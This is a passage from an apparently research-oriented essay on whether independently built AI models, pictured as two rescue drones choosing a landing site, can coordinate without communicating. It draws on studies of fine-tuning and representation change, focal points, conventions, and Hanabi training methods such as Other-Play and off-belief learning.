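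Choi then fine-tuned each model on 10,000 examples, attaching a short instruction to each example in one version and a detailed one in the other.

| Model size (parameters) | Before fine-tuning | After, with short instruction | After, with detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| 4 billion | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| 8 billion | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

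In the two smaller models, fine-tuning reduced sensitivity to wording by 54% to 71%. In the largest, sensitivity fell with one instruction and rose with the other. Neither change is statistically clear by itself, but the difference between them is. Gemma-2-9B showed a similar but uncertain difference, and Mistral-7B did not show it. So if two owners fine-tune the same model on the same examples but describe the task differently, wording may affect one of the resulting models more than the other.

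Choi measures how stable an overall score is, but a stable score doesn't guarantee stable decisions. Two instructions could produce equal scores even though the model ranks different passages first. For coordination, we would want to know how often the top passage changes.

Post-training can also change how strongly a model responds to background information. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from AI. This changes the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so an ideal judge would raise its log odds by ln 16, or about 2.77, for every text. The base models moved by only 6% to 51% of that amount. Five of the six post-trained models moved by 1.3 to 3.9 times as much, partly because their answers were more extreme in general. A partner that had learned from the base model how much such a statement changes its answers would have greatly underestimated the effect after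 post-training.

### Different computations behind the same answer

Fine-tuning can change how a model divides its work between early and late layers. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, split models at about 60% of their depth and combined the early layers of a base model with the late layers of its fine-tuned descendant, and the reverse. Zhou looked at places where the two models preferred different next words, and measured how far the descendant's late layers moved the logits towards the descendant's word. The quantity of interest is

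interaction = gain on the descendant's early layers − gain on the base model's early layers.

If this is near zero, the new late layers work equally well with either set of early layers. If it is positive, they depend on changes that fine-tuning made to the early layers.

Among seven descendants of Llama-3.1-8B, the interaction ranged from −0.54 to +2.20 logits. OpenMath2, which was fine-tuned for mathematics, had the lowest value. On mathematical prompts, its late layers gained 3.43 logits with the base model's early layers and 3.28 with its own. By contrast, across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the instruction-tuned late layers gained an average of 0.76 logits with the base model's early layers and 2.44 with their own model's.

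Zhou also trained two versions of the same model to give identical responses, such as an answer spelled backwards. One version received the request in ordinary words and the other as a made-up code. Both used the requested format at least 99.8% of the time, but the version trained on codes relied more on its own early layers, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B.

This matters if drone B has a copy of the public model that A's owner started from. B could assume that A still represents images as the public model does, and try to learn only A's new decision rule. That might work for a descendant like OpenMath2. It would probably work less well for an instruction-tuned model, because much of the effect of the new late layers depends on changes to the early ones.

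### Similarity after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a model less similar to other models. The image-and-text model CLIP normally has a fairly high neighbour overlap with language models. Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026) found in *To Align or Not To Align* that fine-tuning CLIP to classify images lowered this overlap at all three sizes they tested, from an average of 0.140 to 0.112.

Copies of one model can also diverge when they are fine-tuned on different tasks. The same researchers fine-tuned 14 vision models on eight tasks each, then averaged the weights of pairs of copies that shared a starting model. The more the two copies agreed on nearest neighbours, the more of their accuracy the averaged model kept, with a correlation of 0.67 over 392 pairs. Averaged models kept 84% of the accuracy in the group of pairs that the researchers rated most compatible, compared with 35% in the least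 compatible group.

How much a model's representations change depends on the training data. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) used CKA to compare further-trained versions of Llama-3-8B with the original. Final-layer similarity varied with the collection of texts and with which parts of speech the researchers targeted when modifying the texts. The versions stayed closest to the original when the modifications targeted verbs and moved furthest away when they targeted all parts of speech.

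Fine-tuning may bring two owners' models closer together when both train for the same goal. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) reports that two models partly converged when one was trained to predict people's ratings of English words and the other their ratings of Dutch words. Training on similar material in a question-and-answer format left the base model's representations mostly unchanged. Shared goals are common among owners who buy from the same supplier or follow the same safety standard, but less so among competitors that adapt their products to different customers.

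Even the same owner may not get the same model twice. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B several times with the same method and examples, changing only the random settings. For each version they recorded which internal features tend to be active together in two layers, and kept the 10,000 strongest links. The distance between two versions is

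1 − (links in both) / (links in either).

Supervised fine-tuning moved the model 0.057 to 0.061 from the base, and two runs of the same method ended up 0.034 to 0.038 apart. This means fine-tuning replaced about 300 of the 10,000 links, and two fine-tuned versions differed in about 180. Drone B might therefore be unable to reproduce A even if it knew exactly what A's owner did.

### What survives fine-tuning

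Chen and colleagues' result can equally support the fourth premise, because about 97% of the strongest links survived supervised fine-tuning. Preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers, moved the model only about as far from the base as separate runs were from each other. The researchers couldn't distinguish the effect of light reinforcement learning from this variation between runs, though the model had improved at its task. They also found that a pattern that looked like a product of reinforcement learning came from the base model. These measurements used ordinary text, which might not reveal a change that matters for a particular task.

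Laubrock found similar stability in the representations of the texts themselves. Probes trained on a base model usually worked almost as well on the post-trained version, and vice versa. In the three model families with checkpoints from each stage of training, the CKA between the two versions was at least 0.97 at the text positions, although the small sample of 238 texts probably inflated this figure. At the position where the model forms its answer, CKA fell as low as 0.44. The Gemma 3 models changed more, even at the text positions. An owner who wants to preserve a drone's perception will therefore often succeed, at least approximately.

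Fine-tuning can also make behaviour more uniform. Choi's smaller models became much less sensitive to wording, so a partner that doesn't know the exact instruction can predict them more easily. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 model series at successive stages of post-training. Preference training made their outputs more alike in meaning, while some differences in the form of the text grew. When Nanda and colleagues trained a classifier on steadily larger sets of images, successive versions shared more invariances, until the degree of sharing levelled off.

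This is good evidence that widely used training methods can push models in the same direction. It supports the first half of the fourth premise better than the second half, which is about each owner fine-tuning separately. Public post-training methods aim to produce similar assistants, whereas an owner usually fine-tunes a drone because it doesn't already suit the owner's purpose.

### Predicting a partner after private fine-tuning

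Suppose both makers started from the same public model, and drone B carries a copy of it. Before any fine-tuning, B could estimate what A sees and use the copy to predict A's choice. Once A's owner has fine-tuned A privately, the copy may still be right about most sites, but B can't tell which ones it is now wrong about, even if the two models' representations are still similar. In Laubrock's experiment, probes worked about as well after fine-tuning as before, while the answers about chat messages became worse than guessing.

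The owner may not notice the problem. A developer who tested that model only on news would have seen a large improvement. An owner could likewise fine-tune a drone on snowy roofs, test it only on snowy roofs and never discover that it now judges wet roofs differently. Even if the owner promised in good faith to leave the drone's other behaviour unchanged, the promise would be unreliable.

Old records of A's behaviour can also mislead B. Suppose ten past landings showed that A accepts a wet roof if the water is less than 20 centimetres deep, and private fine-tuning then lowers the limit to 5. B will now be wrong about every roof with 5 to 20 centimetres of water, and it will have no reason to doubt its old estimate, which was precise. A few new landings would correct the estimate if A's choice still depends only on depth. If it now also depends on tint, B must first discover that tint matters.

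Owners could limit this uncertainty without revealing their models or training data. Suppose A's owner runs the old and new versions on 1,000 agreed test floods and reports that the choice changed in 30. If B had predicted the old version correctly in 950 floods, the same predictions must be correct for the new version in at least 920, because each changed choice can make at most one correct prediction wrong. If B's owner also fine-tunes its drone and its choice changes in 20 of the floods, the number of floods in which the two drones agree can fall by at most 50.

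This is a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the models work inside, but it covers only the floods in the test. Both owners would have to include in it the conditions they had fine-tuned their drones for, as well as those they hadn't meant to affect.

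## Focal points and whether different models settle on the same choice

Suppose the school roof and the football pitch are equally safe, open and near the hospital. Both drones assess this correctly and weigh it in the same way, so neither has a reason to prefer one site. According to the fifth premise, the same site will stand out to both. The argument from shared representations looks strongest here, because people often solve such problems without talking, and the models learned from people.

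### Schelling's focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Aharon and colleagues illustrate the idea with two people who each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. Random choices would match 1% of the time, but people do better because many choose 1, 50 or 100.

Standard game theory does not predict this, because each of the 100 matching pairs is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing only their own number, and the theory gives no reason to expect one equilibrium over another. Schelling's explanation, as Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues summarise it in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (2019), is that players use what they both know about the options to form the same expectation about which one they will choose.

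The same option must stand out to both players, but they don't have to agree about the other options. Aharon and colleagues describe a case in which each player sorts the options into groups of interchangeable ones and both find the same option left by itself, so they can both choose it.

### How descriptions create options

Schelling's account does not specify which features make an option stand out, or to whom. The economist Michael Bacharach developed variable frame theory, which starts from the features each player thinks about, called the player's frame. *The Variable Frame Theory of Focal Points* (Bacharach and Bernasconi, 1997) describes players who choose rationally, but whose frames determine which game they are playing.

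*Variable-Frame Level-N Theory* (Bacharach and Stahl, 1997) explains that a player needs some way to single out an object, usually a description, in order to choose it. Suppose there are four objects, a cube and three balls, and two players who think only about shape. Each can choose "the cube", pick one of "the balls" at random, or pick any object at random. If both choose the cube, they always match. If both pick a ball, they match one time in three, and if both pick any object, one time in four. So the cube is the best choice, although the reward for matching on it is no greater than for matching on a ball.

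The players don't need to be very rational to coordinate this way. Bacharach and Stahl also consider a player who ignores the partner, picks a description at random ("the cube" or "a ball") and then picks an object that fits it. This player chooses the cube half the time and each ball one time in six. A partner who expects this will choose the cube, so a slight bias toward the cube and one step of reasoning about the other player are enough.

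A second feature can break the match. Charness and Sontuoso (2023), in *The Doors of Perception*, use coloured blocks like these:

| Block | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cyan | Triangle |
| 2 | Cyan | Diamond |
| 3 | Lavender | Triangle |

Two players who think only about colour both choose block 3, the only lavender one, while two who think only about shape both choose block 2, the only diamond. If the first player thinks only about colour but the second notices both features, the second sees two odd ones out and has to guess which feature the first is thinking about. If the second guesses shape, they choose different blocks. The first player can't allow for this, because anyone who wonders whether a partner has noticed the shapes is already thinking about shape.

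Charness and Sontuoso tested this with 108 participants, who played ten games with three blocks each and earned $1.25 for every match. Half of them, but not their partners, first had to estimate how likely others were to have noticed the blocks' colours, shapes and order. The questions favoured no particular feature. From the choices, the researchers calculated that two players who had not been asked the questions would match 50.2% of the time, but that pairs in which one player had been asked would match only 44.6% of the time. The rate for these mixed pairs was lower in all six sessions. Players who had answered the questions chose the top block more often (50% of the time, against 40%), probably because the questions had made them think about order.

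A rarer feature singles out fewer objects, but a partner may be less likely to notice it. Suppose ten blocks include four red ones, which everyone notices, and two blue ones with a faint wood grain, which each player notices with probability *p*. If everyone picks a red block at random, any two players match one time in four. If everyone who notices the grain instead picks one of the two grained blocks at random, a player who notices it matches a partner with probability *p*/2, so the grain is the better choice only if more than half of the players notice it. Bacharach and Bernasconi report that people in their experiment made this kind of trade-off.

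To coordinate on a focal point, players need some idea of what others notice. Charness and Sontuoso criticise variable frame theory for assuming that players who notice a feature know how many others do. In their experiment, players' estimates of that number varied widely between people and from game to game. A drone with no experience of its partner's model would have even less basis for an estimate.

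A player's frame contains only the features it takes into account when choosing, so shared representations make a common frame possible but don't ensure it. Charness and Sontuoso point out that people who can tell colours apart may still not think about colour. Laubrock found a similar gap between what language models represent and what they use. Two drones may both represent the colour of every roof, but a red roof is a focal point only if both take colour into account when choosing.

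### Picking, guessing and coordinating

Two players may choose the same option because they both like it, because each guesses what the other likes, or because both look for an option that would help them match. Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues tested these explanations separately in experiments published in 2010, with about 50 people each in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Under the "pick" instruction, participants simply chose an option. Under "guess", they tried to name a randomly assigned partner's choice. Under "coordinate", both partners tried to choose the same option.

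One question in the Nottingham experiment listed Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People who picked for themselves chose a wide range of places, but those who guessed another person's pick or tried to match a partner chose Florida by a large margin. Personal taste therefore can't explain most of their agreement.

The coordination index measures this agreement as the probability that two answers drawn at random from the group are the same. If *n* people answer and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, the index is

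CI = Σ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

Suppose ten people choose from five options, and six pick Florida, two Nevada, one Colorado and one Ontario. The numerator is 6 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 32 and the denominator is 10 × 9 = 90, so the index is 0.356. Multiplying by the number of options gives a normalised index of 1.78. Random choices would average 1, and a unanimous group would score 5.

### Language models on the same questions

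Aharon and colleagues gave the 14 Amsterdam questions and the 14 Nottingham questions to more than 20 language models. Each model answered every question 90 times, 30 in each of three random option orders. The main comparison combined seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. When asked to pick, this mixed group agreed more than people did. When asked to guess or coordinate, it was still competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions.

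Models from the same family agreed more. The table shows normalised scores for people and for two families, first with the ordinary instructions and then with a prompt about local culture.

| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen | Llama, culture prompt | Qwen, culture prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.00 |
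| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 | 2.47 | 2.58 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

With the ordinary instructions, both model families scored higher than people in most rows. But when the instruction changed from "pick" to "coordinate", people's scores rose by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, while the models' scores rose by only 0.15 to 0.29. People changed their answers a great deal when they had a partner to match, whereas the models already agreed when told only to pick.

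These scores are also a weaker measure of agreement between different models than they seem. Aharon and colleagues pooled the answers of each family's models before calculating the index, so it counts many pairs in which both answers come from the same model. Suppose one model says "Florida" all 90 times and another says "Ontario" all 90 times. The two models never match, but nearly half of the pooled pairs do, which gives a normalised score of about 2.5. That is higher than either score for Qwen under "coordinate" with the ordinary instructions. For drones from different makers, we would want to count only pairs with one answer from each model.

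A habit of choosing the first option can also raise the score. If a different option came first in each of the three orders, a model that always chose the first would score about 1.6 on a question with five options, well above people's scores for "pick". This habit would help two drones only if they listed the sites in the same order, which they have little reason to do if they approach the town from different sides.

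### What stands out to a language model

The models chose the first option almost every time on the question about Florida. When Aharon and colleagues recommended an option entirely different from the others, the models switched to Ontario, the only Canadian province on the list. Their "coordinate" score was then 2.86, almost the same as people's 2.88. But a model that chose Ontario would not match a person who chose Florida, so two groups can have equal scores without sharing a focal point.

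On another question, people who were trying to coordinate overwhelmingly chose "win money" over champagne, chocolate, a trophy and nothing, and scored 4.33. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly below the 2.80 they scored when picking without trying to coordinate. When prompted to choose something different, they favoured "win nothing".

The models sometimes chose an option based on a feature that few people would think about. Among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to guess 2000, while models frequently chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. Variable frame theory predicts that this choice helps coordination only if the partner is also thinking about prime numbers.

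More reasoning did not clearly improve coordination in GPT-oss, and sometimes made it worse. The larger version often produced an elaborate argument and then chose whichever option came first in the shuffled list. With high reasoning and the culture prompt, it often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the English football league. It also chose red from a list of colours because red is the club's colour. Longer reasoning can uncover more features, each a possible focal point that the partner may have missed.

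The culture prompt still helped overall. Its "coordinate" version told the model that it and its human partner were both from Nottingham, and asked it to choose what the two of them would like. One question gave a choice of five times in the week, and people overwhelmingly guessed Saturday night. The models had split between two answers, but with this prompt they almost always chose Saturday night and scored 4.74. The prompt narrowed the features that the models considered, as a shared frame does. However, somebody had to give all the models the same prompt, and two competing drone makers would have to agree on one beforehand.

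People and models coordinated less well with each other than expected from their separate scores. When Aharon and colleagues mixed GPT-oss-120B's "coordinate" answers with people's, the normalised index was 0.54 lower than for people alone in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. The culture prompt reduced these gaps to 0.09 and 0.49.

Their search-and-rescue experiment is closer to the case of the drones. It showed GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro maps of 65 real incidents in which hikers went missing, along with where each hiker was found. The models judged whether each place was salient enough to be a plausible search target, such as a trail junction or a lakeshore. GPT-5.5 classified 36 of the places as salient and Gemini 19, so they must have disagreed on at least 17. The models did not share a standard for what stands out on a map, though Gemini may simply have been stricter, and both might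 still choose the same spot if they had to meet somewhere.

### Five developers' models and 75 prompts

An informal experiment tested matching between competing developers' models more directly. It gave 75 short prompts to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model knew that it would earn a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer. (The scoring ignored capital letters and punctuation.)

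On average, a pair of models matched about 43% of the time. Each model earned a point for every other model it matched on a prompt, and average scores per prompt ranged from 1.64 for Gemini to 1.84 for GPT-5, out of a possible 4. The five models earned 644 points in total, and each match gave a point to both models in the pair, so there were 322 matches. Five models form ten pairs, so the 75 prompts gave 750 chances to match.

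The models' level of agreement is impressive for questions with so many possible answers. They did well on concrete prompts such as "A capital in Europe", for which they chose "Paris". They also found some less obvious focal points. Asked for a minor lake, all five answered "pond". They did worse on many of the open-ended prompts, such as "A surprising word", but they also failed to agree unanimously on some concrete ones, including a moon, an island and an AI model.

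The drones' problem may be easier, since they choose from a few visible sites rather than from every word in the language. But with only two sites, random choice succeeds half the time, so we can't infer from the 43% match rate on open-ended prompts how often the drones would land together. The experiment also had no "pick" condition, so we don't know how many of the 322 matches would have occurred if nobody had mentioned the other models.

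### When the payoffs differ

So far, both players have cared only about matching. If they also disagree about which match is better, focal points become much less effective.

In an experiment by Isoni and colleagues with 118 students, two players each had a base on a grid with two discs, and earned money only if they claimed different discs. When each base was closer to a different disc, the natural solution was for each player to take the nearer one. With both discs worth £10, players coordinated 80% of the time with this cue and 48% without it. When one disc was worth £10 to either player and the other £11, they coordinated only 58% of the time with the cue. With values of £5 and £16, the figure was 52%.

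Conflict can even reduce coordination below chance. Suppose each player independently claims the more valuable disc with probability *q*. They coordinate only if exactly one of them does, which has probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). This is at most one half, and it is only 0.32 when *q* is 0.8. Isoni and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Crawford and colleagues in which payoff differences of just 2% led people to coordinate less often than they would have by choosing at random.

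Coordination stayed well below 80% even when the payoffs were hidden. Players coordinated 52% and 51% of the time when they knew only what the discs were worth to themselves, and 64% and 62% of the time when they knew neither player's values. So if landing on the school roof saves drone A a little battery power and landing on the pitch saves drone B some, keeping these preferences private may not restore the focal point.

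Aharon and colleagues tested language models on a related game called the Bargaining Table. Two players, Blue and Yellow, see several discs on a board, and each privately assigns every disc to one of them. If they assign a disc to the same player, that player earns its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value. One game had five discs worth 12 points in total. If both players assigned every disc to the nearer player, they would earn 6 points each. If Blue also claimed the 3-point disc at the top of Yellow's side and Yellow didn't change its choices, Blue would end with 5.4 points and Yellow with 2.4. If both claimed every disc, they would lose 2.4 points each.

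In one experiment, GPT-oss was matched with the recorded choices of university students. Over ten games, the two sides together earned about 61 points, compared with 51 when both players were human and a loss of 42 when both claimed everything. The larger version of GPT-oss did better than the smaller one, but more reasoning did not improve the results. GPT-oss behaved much like a program that assigns each disc to the nearer player. This is evidence that a focal rule can still work despite some conflict. However, the recorded human choices could not adapt to the model, and the experiment did not pair models from different developers.

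Players who want the same outcome can still fail to coordinate when their options have different payoffs. Hayler and colleagues had models write programs to play a game in which they could coordinate either on a lever that paid slightly more (1.01) or on one marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. Either rule would have worked if both models had used it, but although they agreed about the labels and the payoffs, they differed about which mattered more.

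### Why the models match

Shared representations could explain the matches, since models that describe the options in the same way should find the same ones unusual. Shared training text could also explain them, since "Paris" may be the capital that comes up most often, much like "oak" in *The One-Word Census*. Or the models may reason about what their partner will choose.

The evidence that models reason about their partners is mixed. The small difference between "pick" and "coordinate" counts against it, at least for the older open models in that comparison. So does a result from Hayler and colleagues. In their game, one player sees a cat or a dog and can either signal which it is with a lamp or pay to remove a wall so that the partner sees the animal too. At first, GPT-5.2 paid in about 75% of cases. When it was told that its partner was an identical copy, it paid in only about 5% and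 otherwise turned on the lamp whichever animal it saw, which gave the partner no information. Higher reasoning effort made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the safe option more often, but it was associated with worse coordination in some smaller models.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that the other player was running the same model, then tested them on games that reward matching choices and games that reward different ones. They scored the results from −1 for the worst possible outcome, through 0 for a standard game-theoretic benchmark, to 1 for the best. Several small open models scored above 0 when they had to match but below −0.5 when they had to differ. A shared habit explains both results, because it leads two copies to the same choice whether or not matching helps them.

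The two frontier models in the study, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well on both kinds of game, which a shared habit alone can't explain. Each model probably found some difference between the two players' roles and expected its copy to use that difference too. Strong models may therefore be able to reason about a partner, but each of these models knew its partner was a copy of itself.

Separating shared representations from shared text is harder, because similar training text could produce both similar representations and similar favourite answers. Potter and colleagues' finding that more similar pairs cooperate better fits either explanation. Hayler and colleagues renamed the lamp signals and translated the game into German, and both changes altered the models' choices even though the payoffs stayed the same. But changing the wording affects both the representation and the associations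 with training text.

A better experiment would use newly generated objects with invented names, which no model could have met in training. Each set would have one object with an odd colour and another with an odd shape, and each model would receive the objects in its own random order. Researchers would run all three instructions and count only matches between different developers' models. In some trials, they would also tell each model that its partner sees only in black and white. The three explanations predict different results:

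| Main cause of matching | Invented objects | "Coordinate" compared with "pick" | Partner cannot see colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared training text | Matching falls close to chance | Little change | Little change |
| Shared representations | Matching stays above chance | Little change | Little change |
| Reasoning about the partner | Matching stays above chance | Matching rises | Models switch to the odd shape |

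The causes could also work together. A model might use a shared representation to find the odd objects and then reason about which one its partner will notice. Researchers could test the representation's role directly by removing colour information from one model's internal representation and leaving the other model unchanged. If shared representations produce the matches, the two models should stop agreeing on objects with an odd colour but still agree on those with an odd shape.

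## Conventions that shared representations do not supply

A focal point works only if one option stands out. Suppose the flood leaves two equally good roofs, one at the north end of the town and one at the south, and neither stands out. If the drones' representations matched perfectly, both would rate the roofs as equally good, but they could still choose different ones. Sometimes the parties must choose differently, as when two vehicles meet at a bridge that can hold only one. If the same option stands out to both, they are more likely to collide. People usually solve such problems with a convention.

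### Convention and mutual expectation

In Lewis's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a social convention is a regularity that some group widely follows, but not every regularity is a convention. Everyone eats and sleeps, for example. Driving on the right is different because it meets all four of Lewis's main conditions:

1. Nearly everyone in the group drives on the right.
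2. Nearly everyone expects the others to do so.
3. Each driver prefers the right as long as the others keep to it.
4. Driving on the left would have worked as well if everyone had done that instead.

The fourth condition explains why shared representations can't supply a convention by themselves. Suppose both drones follow the rule "if two sites are equally good, take the northern one". If we change the rule to "take the southern one" in both drones, they still land together, but if we change it in only one, the mission fails. Neither change alters the drones' representations of the town.

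Similar training might give both drones the same habit, which would meet the first condition but not the second. That is enough for drones that never consider what their partner will do. A drone that does consider it also needs to expect the partner to follow the habit, and the lamp game from Hayler and colleagues shows how strong this expectation must be. If the second player guesses the animal correctly, the pair earns 10 points, and if not, it loses 10. Removing the wall costs 5 points but makes the guess certain, for a total of 5. If the first player uses the lamp instead, and the second reads it correctly with probability *p*, the average result is

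10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10.

This is more than 5 only if *p* is above 0.75. Even if two players share the habit of lighting the lamp for a cat, each could still expect to do better by paying to remove the wall.

Repeated interaction can create the missing expectation, but similar agents may end up with opposite conventions. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) simulates groups of agents that meet in random pairs. Each agent in a pair chooses one of two words, both gain points if the words match, and each remembers its last five encounters. When the words were "her" and "his", groups based on Qwen and Phi models settled on "her", while groups based on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his", even though the individual agents had nearly identical tendencies before they interacted.

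Each of these groups contained copies of a single model, so the study doesn't show what a mixed group would do. But it suggests that two makers could each have their drones practise together, see perfect coordination within their own fleet, and find out only in a joint mission that one fleet goes north and the other south.

### When the parties must choose differently

Two identical robots stand in identical rooms, each with a red door and a blue door. Both red doors lead to one narrow corridor and both blue doors to another, so the robots collide if they choose the same colour. If their program is deterministic, they always make the same choice and collide. They collide again if they retry, because both remember the same collision and their inputs are still identical.

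If each robot chooses a door by tossing a fair coin, they choose different doors in two of the four equally likely outcomes, so they succeed half the time. If they can keep trying, the chance that they still collide after *n* attempts is 1/2ⁿ, which is below one in a thousand after ten. Two drones that each get only one landing have only a 50% chance of success.

The robots could do better if something distinguished them, such as a serial number. The rule "the lower number takes the red door" always works if each robot knows both numbers and expects the other to follow it. Identical behaviour can also work if the robots' positions differ in the right way. For example, two people who meet head-on in a corridor pass safely if each keeps to their own right.

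Real vehicles also have this problem. Hayler and colleagues describe a video of two Waymo cars that hesitate at a narrow passage because each is trying to let the other through. Such caution works well with assertive human drivers, but two equally cautious cars can block each other.

The researchers turned this into a game on a row of five tiles. Two agents start at opposite ends and must swap places, but the middle tile has room for only one. If both try to enter it at once, neither moves. If they follow a rule that the agent from the left goes first, both can get across in six turns. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2, each playing with a copy of itself, almost never got stuck. Each copy knew which end it had started from, so the two were not in identical situations.

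The models did worse when both agents started on the same side of a fragile bridge, which collapses if both stay on it too long. Pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast failed in 14% of games and pairs of GPT-5.2 in 10%. In this game, too, either agent can go first, as long as both agree on which one.

### Hanabi and partners from other training runs

The card game Hanabi has become a standard test of coordination because success depends heavily on what players infer from each other's actions. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards and sees the partner's cards but not their own. Together they try to build a stack in each of five colours, from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or uses one of a limited supply of tokens to give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's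 hand.

In the card game Hanabi, a hint of "green" means only that certain cards are green under the rules. Two players may have a convention of hinting a card's colour only if the card is ready to play, so "green" also means "play this". That saves hints, but a partner who doesn't know the convention may leave a playable card in hand.

AI agents usually learn such games through self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tested whether conventions learned this way carry over to new partners. They trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using three random starting points for each of four network designs. The agents then played with their own training partners and, in cross-play, with the other agents trained by the same method.

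| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD, an existing self-play method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The SAD agents played almost perfectly with their own partners but were nearly useless when paired with one another. In one mismatched pair, the first agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and the second took it to mean "play your second card". Both agents understood the rules and saw the hint correctly. In the terms used for the drones, a perfect match between *r* and *r*′ would not have prevented this mistake.

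The drop to 2.52 is an extreme case, partly because the agents had different network designs. Hu and colleagues mention that a self-play agent, chosen for doing well in cross-play, averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. The card-prediction task, in which an agent learns to judge whether its cards are playable, also greatly improved cross-play without addressing conventions directly. Similar designs and a better grasp of the facts can reduce the problem considerably, but competing drone makers can share the facts more easily than the designs.

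### Training without arbitrary conventions

Hu and colleagues introduced Other-Play, a method that discourages agents from relying on labels that a new partner might use differently. Suppose two drones can land on the northern roof, the southern roof or a muddy field. The mission is worth 1 if they meet on either roof, 0.9 if they meet in the field, and nothing if they separate. In self-play, a drone and its copy might settle on the northern roof and score 1 every time, but a drone from another training run might settle on the southern one. Across many pairs of drones from different runs, those that go to a roof meet half the time and average 0.5.

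Other-Play randomly swaps the two roofs in the partner's view during training. A habit of going north now earns only 0.5, because half the time the swap sends the partner south. Going to the field still earns 0.9, so the drones learn to go there. Formally, if *J*(*a*, *b*) is the average score when the two players follow strategies *a* and *b*, Other-Play looks for the strategies that maximise the average of

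*J*(*π*₁, *φ*(*π*₂))

over all relabellings *φ* that leave the game unchanged. In Hanabi, these are the 120 ways to rearrange the five colours.

Hu and colleagues proved that if the maker of one agent uses Other-Play, the maker of its partner can do no better than to use it too, among learning methods that can't use labels. The method also improved play with people. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

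Somebody must give Other-Play a list of symmetries, and some arbitrary conventions don't depend on any of them. One agent trained with this method used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Rearranging the colours leaves this rule unchanged, so the training didn't discourage it.

A later method addresses this by restricting what agents read into past actions. In off-belief learning, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, introduced, an agent treats everything its partner has done so far as random, but expects the partner to play well from now on. In the lamp game, it works as follows:

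1. The second player treats the lamp as random, so the lamp reveals nothing about the animal. Guessing would earn 0 on average, so this player takes a guaranteed 0.5 instead.
2. The first player knows this. Using the lamp would therefore earn 0.5, ending the game immediately would earn 1, and removing the wall would earn 10 − 5 = 5.
3. The first player removes the wall.

Agents trained by off-belief learning don't have to guess what the lamp means, so agents from different runs reach the same solution. In ten runs, pairs of these agents scored 5, while pairs trained by self-play scored 10 if their lamp codes happened to match and −10 if they didn't.

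In Hanabi, agents trained this way averaged 20.92 points with their own partners and 20.85 with agents from other runs. Hu and colleagues then repeated the procedure, with each new level of agents assuming that past actions came from the previous level instead of from a random player. This lets agents infer that a partner probably had a reason for giving a hint. Fourth-level agents averaged 24.10 and 23.76, respectively. These agents also averaged 16.76 with a model trained to imitate human players, compared with 8.55 for Other-Play agents.

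Off-belief learning provably has only one solution for a given starting strategy and a fixed amount of randomness. This guarantees agreement, but the guarantee comes from a shared learning rule, not from similar representations. It applies only to games in which players take turns. If two players act at once, the designer has to put them in an artificial order, and a different order can lead to a different solution.

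Even then, the unique solution that off-belief learning gives may not help the two drones. Suppose they choose between the northern and southern roofs, with no muddy field, and the designer treats A's choice as coming first, hidden from B. B assumes that A chose at random, so both roofs look equally good and B picks each with probability one half. A then has no reason to prefer either roof, so it does the same.

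### Different implementations of one method

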